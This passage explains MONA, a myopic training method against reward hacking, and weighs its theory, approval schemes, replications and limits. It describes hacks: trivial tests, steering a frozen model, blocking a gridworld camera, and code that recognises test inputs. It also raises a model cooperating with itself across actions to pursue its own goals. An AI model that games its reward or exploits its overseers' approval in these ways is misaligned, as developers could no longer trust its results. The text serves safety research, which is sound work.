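In language models and image models, a one-step horizon did little harm when each step's credit came from an accurate prediction of the final reward. In MONA, such accuracy brings back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that earns the highest total reward. They offer this as evidence that myopic training can be competitive, but if the reward has a loophole, that policy exploits it.

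Myopic training's protection against reward hacking therefore depends heavily on how developers score each step. In the test-writing task, scoring each step by sampling fresh completions from it, as VinePPO does, would favour trivial tests, because the completed programs would pass them. Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of failure in another task, where a frozen model completed each attempt and the result served as approval. The agent learned to steer the frozen model towards the unintended outcome, even though its training was still myopic.

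They rank ways to produce approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better to judge whether the action looks useful for an agent that will continue on its own. A prediction market is riskier, because traders may correctly foresee a high reward without caring how it comes about. The riskiest method, in which the overseer watches the whole episode and then assigns credit, recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

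Filan was concerned about an overseer who foresees that a step will lead to high reward but doesn't foresee the hack that produces it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step for that reason, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will object. Filan took the idea from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, in which a person approves the opening of a book after imagining it finished and successful, without realising that it will be propaganda. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with a prediction market, but thought it unlikely for a person thinking through the plan.

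Heath tried to replace the gridworld's ideal approval with learned approval. He trained one classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict the hack, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. An agent that rarely succeeds at the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

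### Existing habits and shared weights

Removing an incentive does not by itself remove a habit the model already has. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the gridworld by starting MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. However, the approval came from a policy that never hacks, so blocking the camera counted as wasted time. If blocking and not blocking had earned equal approval, nothing in the objective would have pushed the agent to change.

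A language model can also plan without learning to from distant rewards, because its training text comes from people who plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its later steps to pursuing them. Although MONA does not reward this behaviour, it does not prevent it.

The theorem also does not cover spillover through shared weights. It considers what each action gains from its own score, but the same network wrote the tests and the programs, so each update for a program could also change how the network wrote tests. In the earlier example with two choices, spillover alone pushed the early choice in the wrong direction.

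Spillover did not produce the hack in the test-writing experiment. The two steps had different prompts, which may have limited spillover between them, and the test ratings could counteract any drift towards trivial tests. Ratings that treated all correct tests alike would not do this. Training separate weights for the two steps would show how much spillover occurred, but the published experiments do not include this comparison.

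Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests that a model trained on a separate score for each action might come to care only about the credit for its current action, and that a developer could use MONA to encourage this deliberately. Such a model might be safer than one that pursues reward over a whole task, because a single action is rarely enough to seize control. But the model could still cooperate with itself across actions for mutual benefit, and according to the post, the difficulty of arranging this offers little reassurance.

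### What MONA leaves unsolved and what it costs

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In some test-writing runs, the agent wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. An ordinary patch, the length penalty, removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to find and fix, as long as each step is small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For a research agent, Lindner suggested evaluating its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. In the gridworld, the safe horizon was longer when hacks took more work, but a developer would not know in advance how much work the easiest hack takes.

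MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move looked like a mistake, but it proved brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated the loss, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often judge a move they would never have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this. If approval is the reward an expert could expect after taking over, MONA does at least as well as the expert. To measure how much better than the expert it can do, Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur.

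A commenter on the blog post worried that training would lead computer-using agents to take actions that impress the overseer but accomplish nothing. Someone replied that the agent might be inefficient but would still be useful, since an overseer who approves a wrong click can approve going back at the next step. They also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which seemed safe and would help avoid simple mistakes.

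Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They preferred to monitor for reward hacking and fix it when it appeared. They developed MONA for much more capable systems, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, includes the method but cautions that short horizons reduce performance and that a very capable agent could still exploit the approval.

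The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) listed MONA among the defences for agents that act over many steps. But MONA's experiments with language models had only two steps, and its longer tasks took place on a grid. The MONA researchers had first tried more realistic settings, but could not get multi-step reinforcement learning to work well enough on the models they had. Lindner expected this to be much easier by mid-2025, and he most wanted to see a realistic test as a follow-up.
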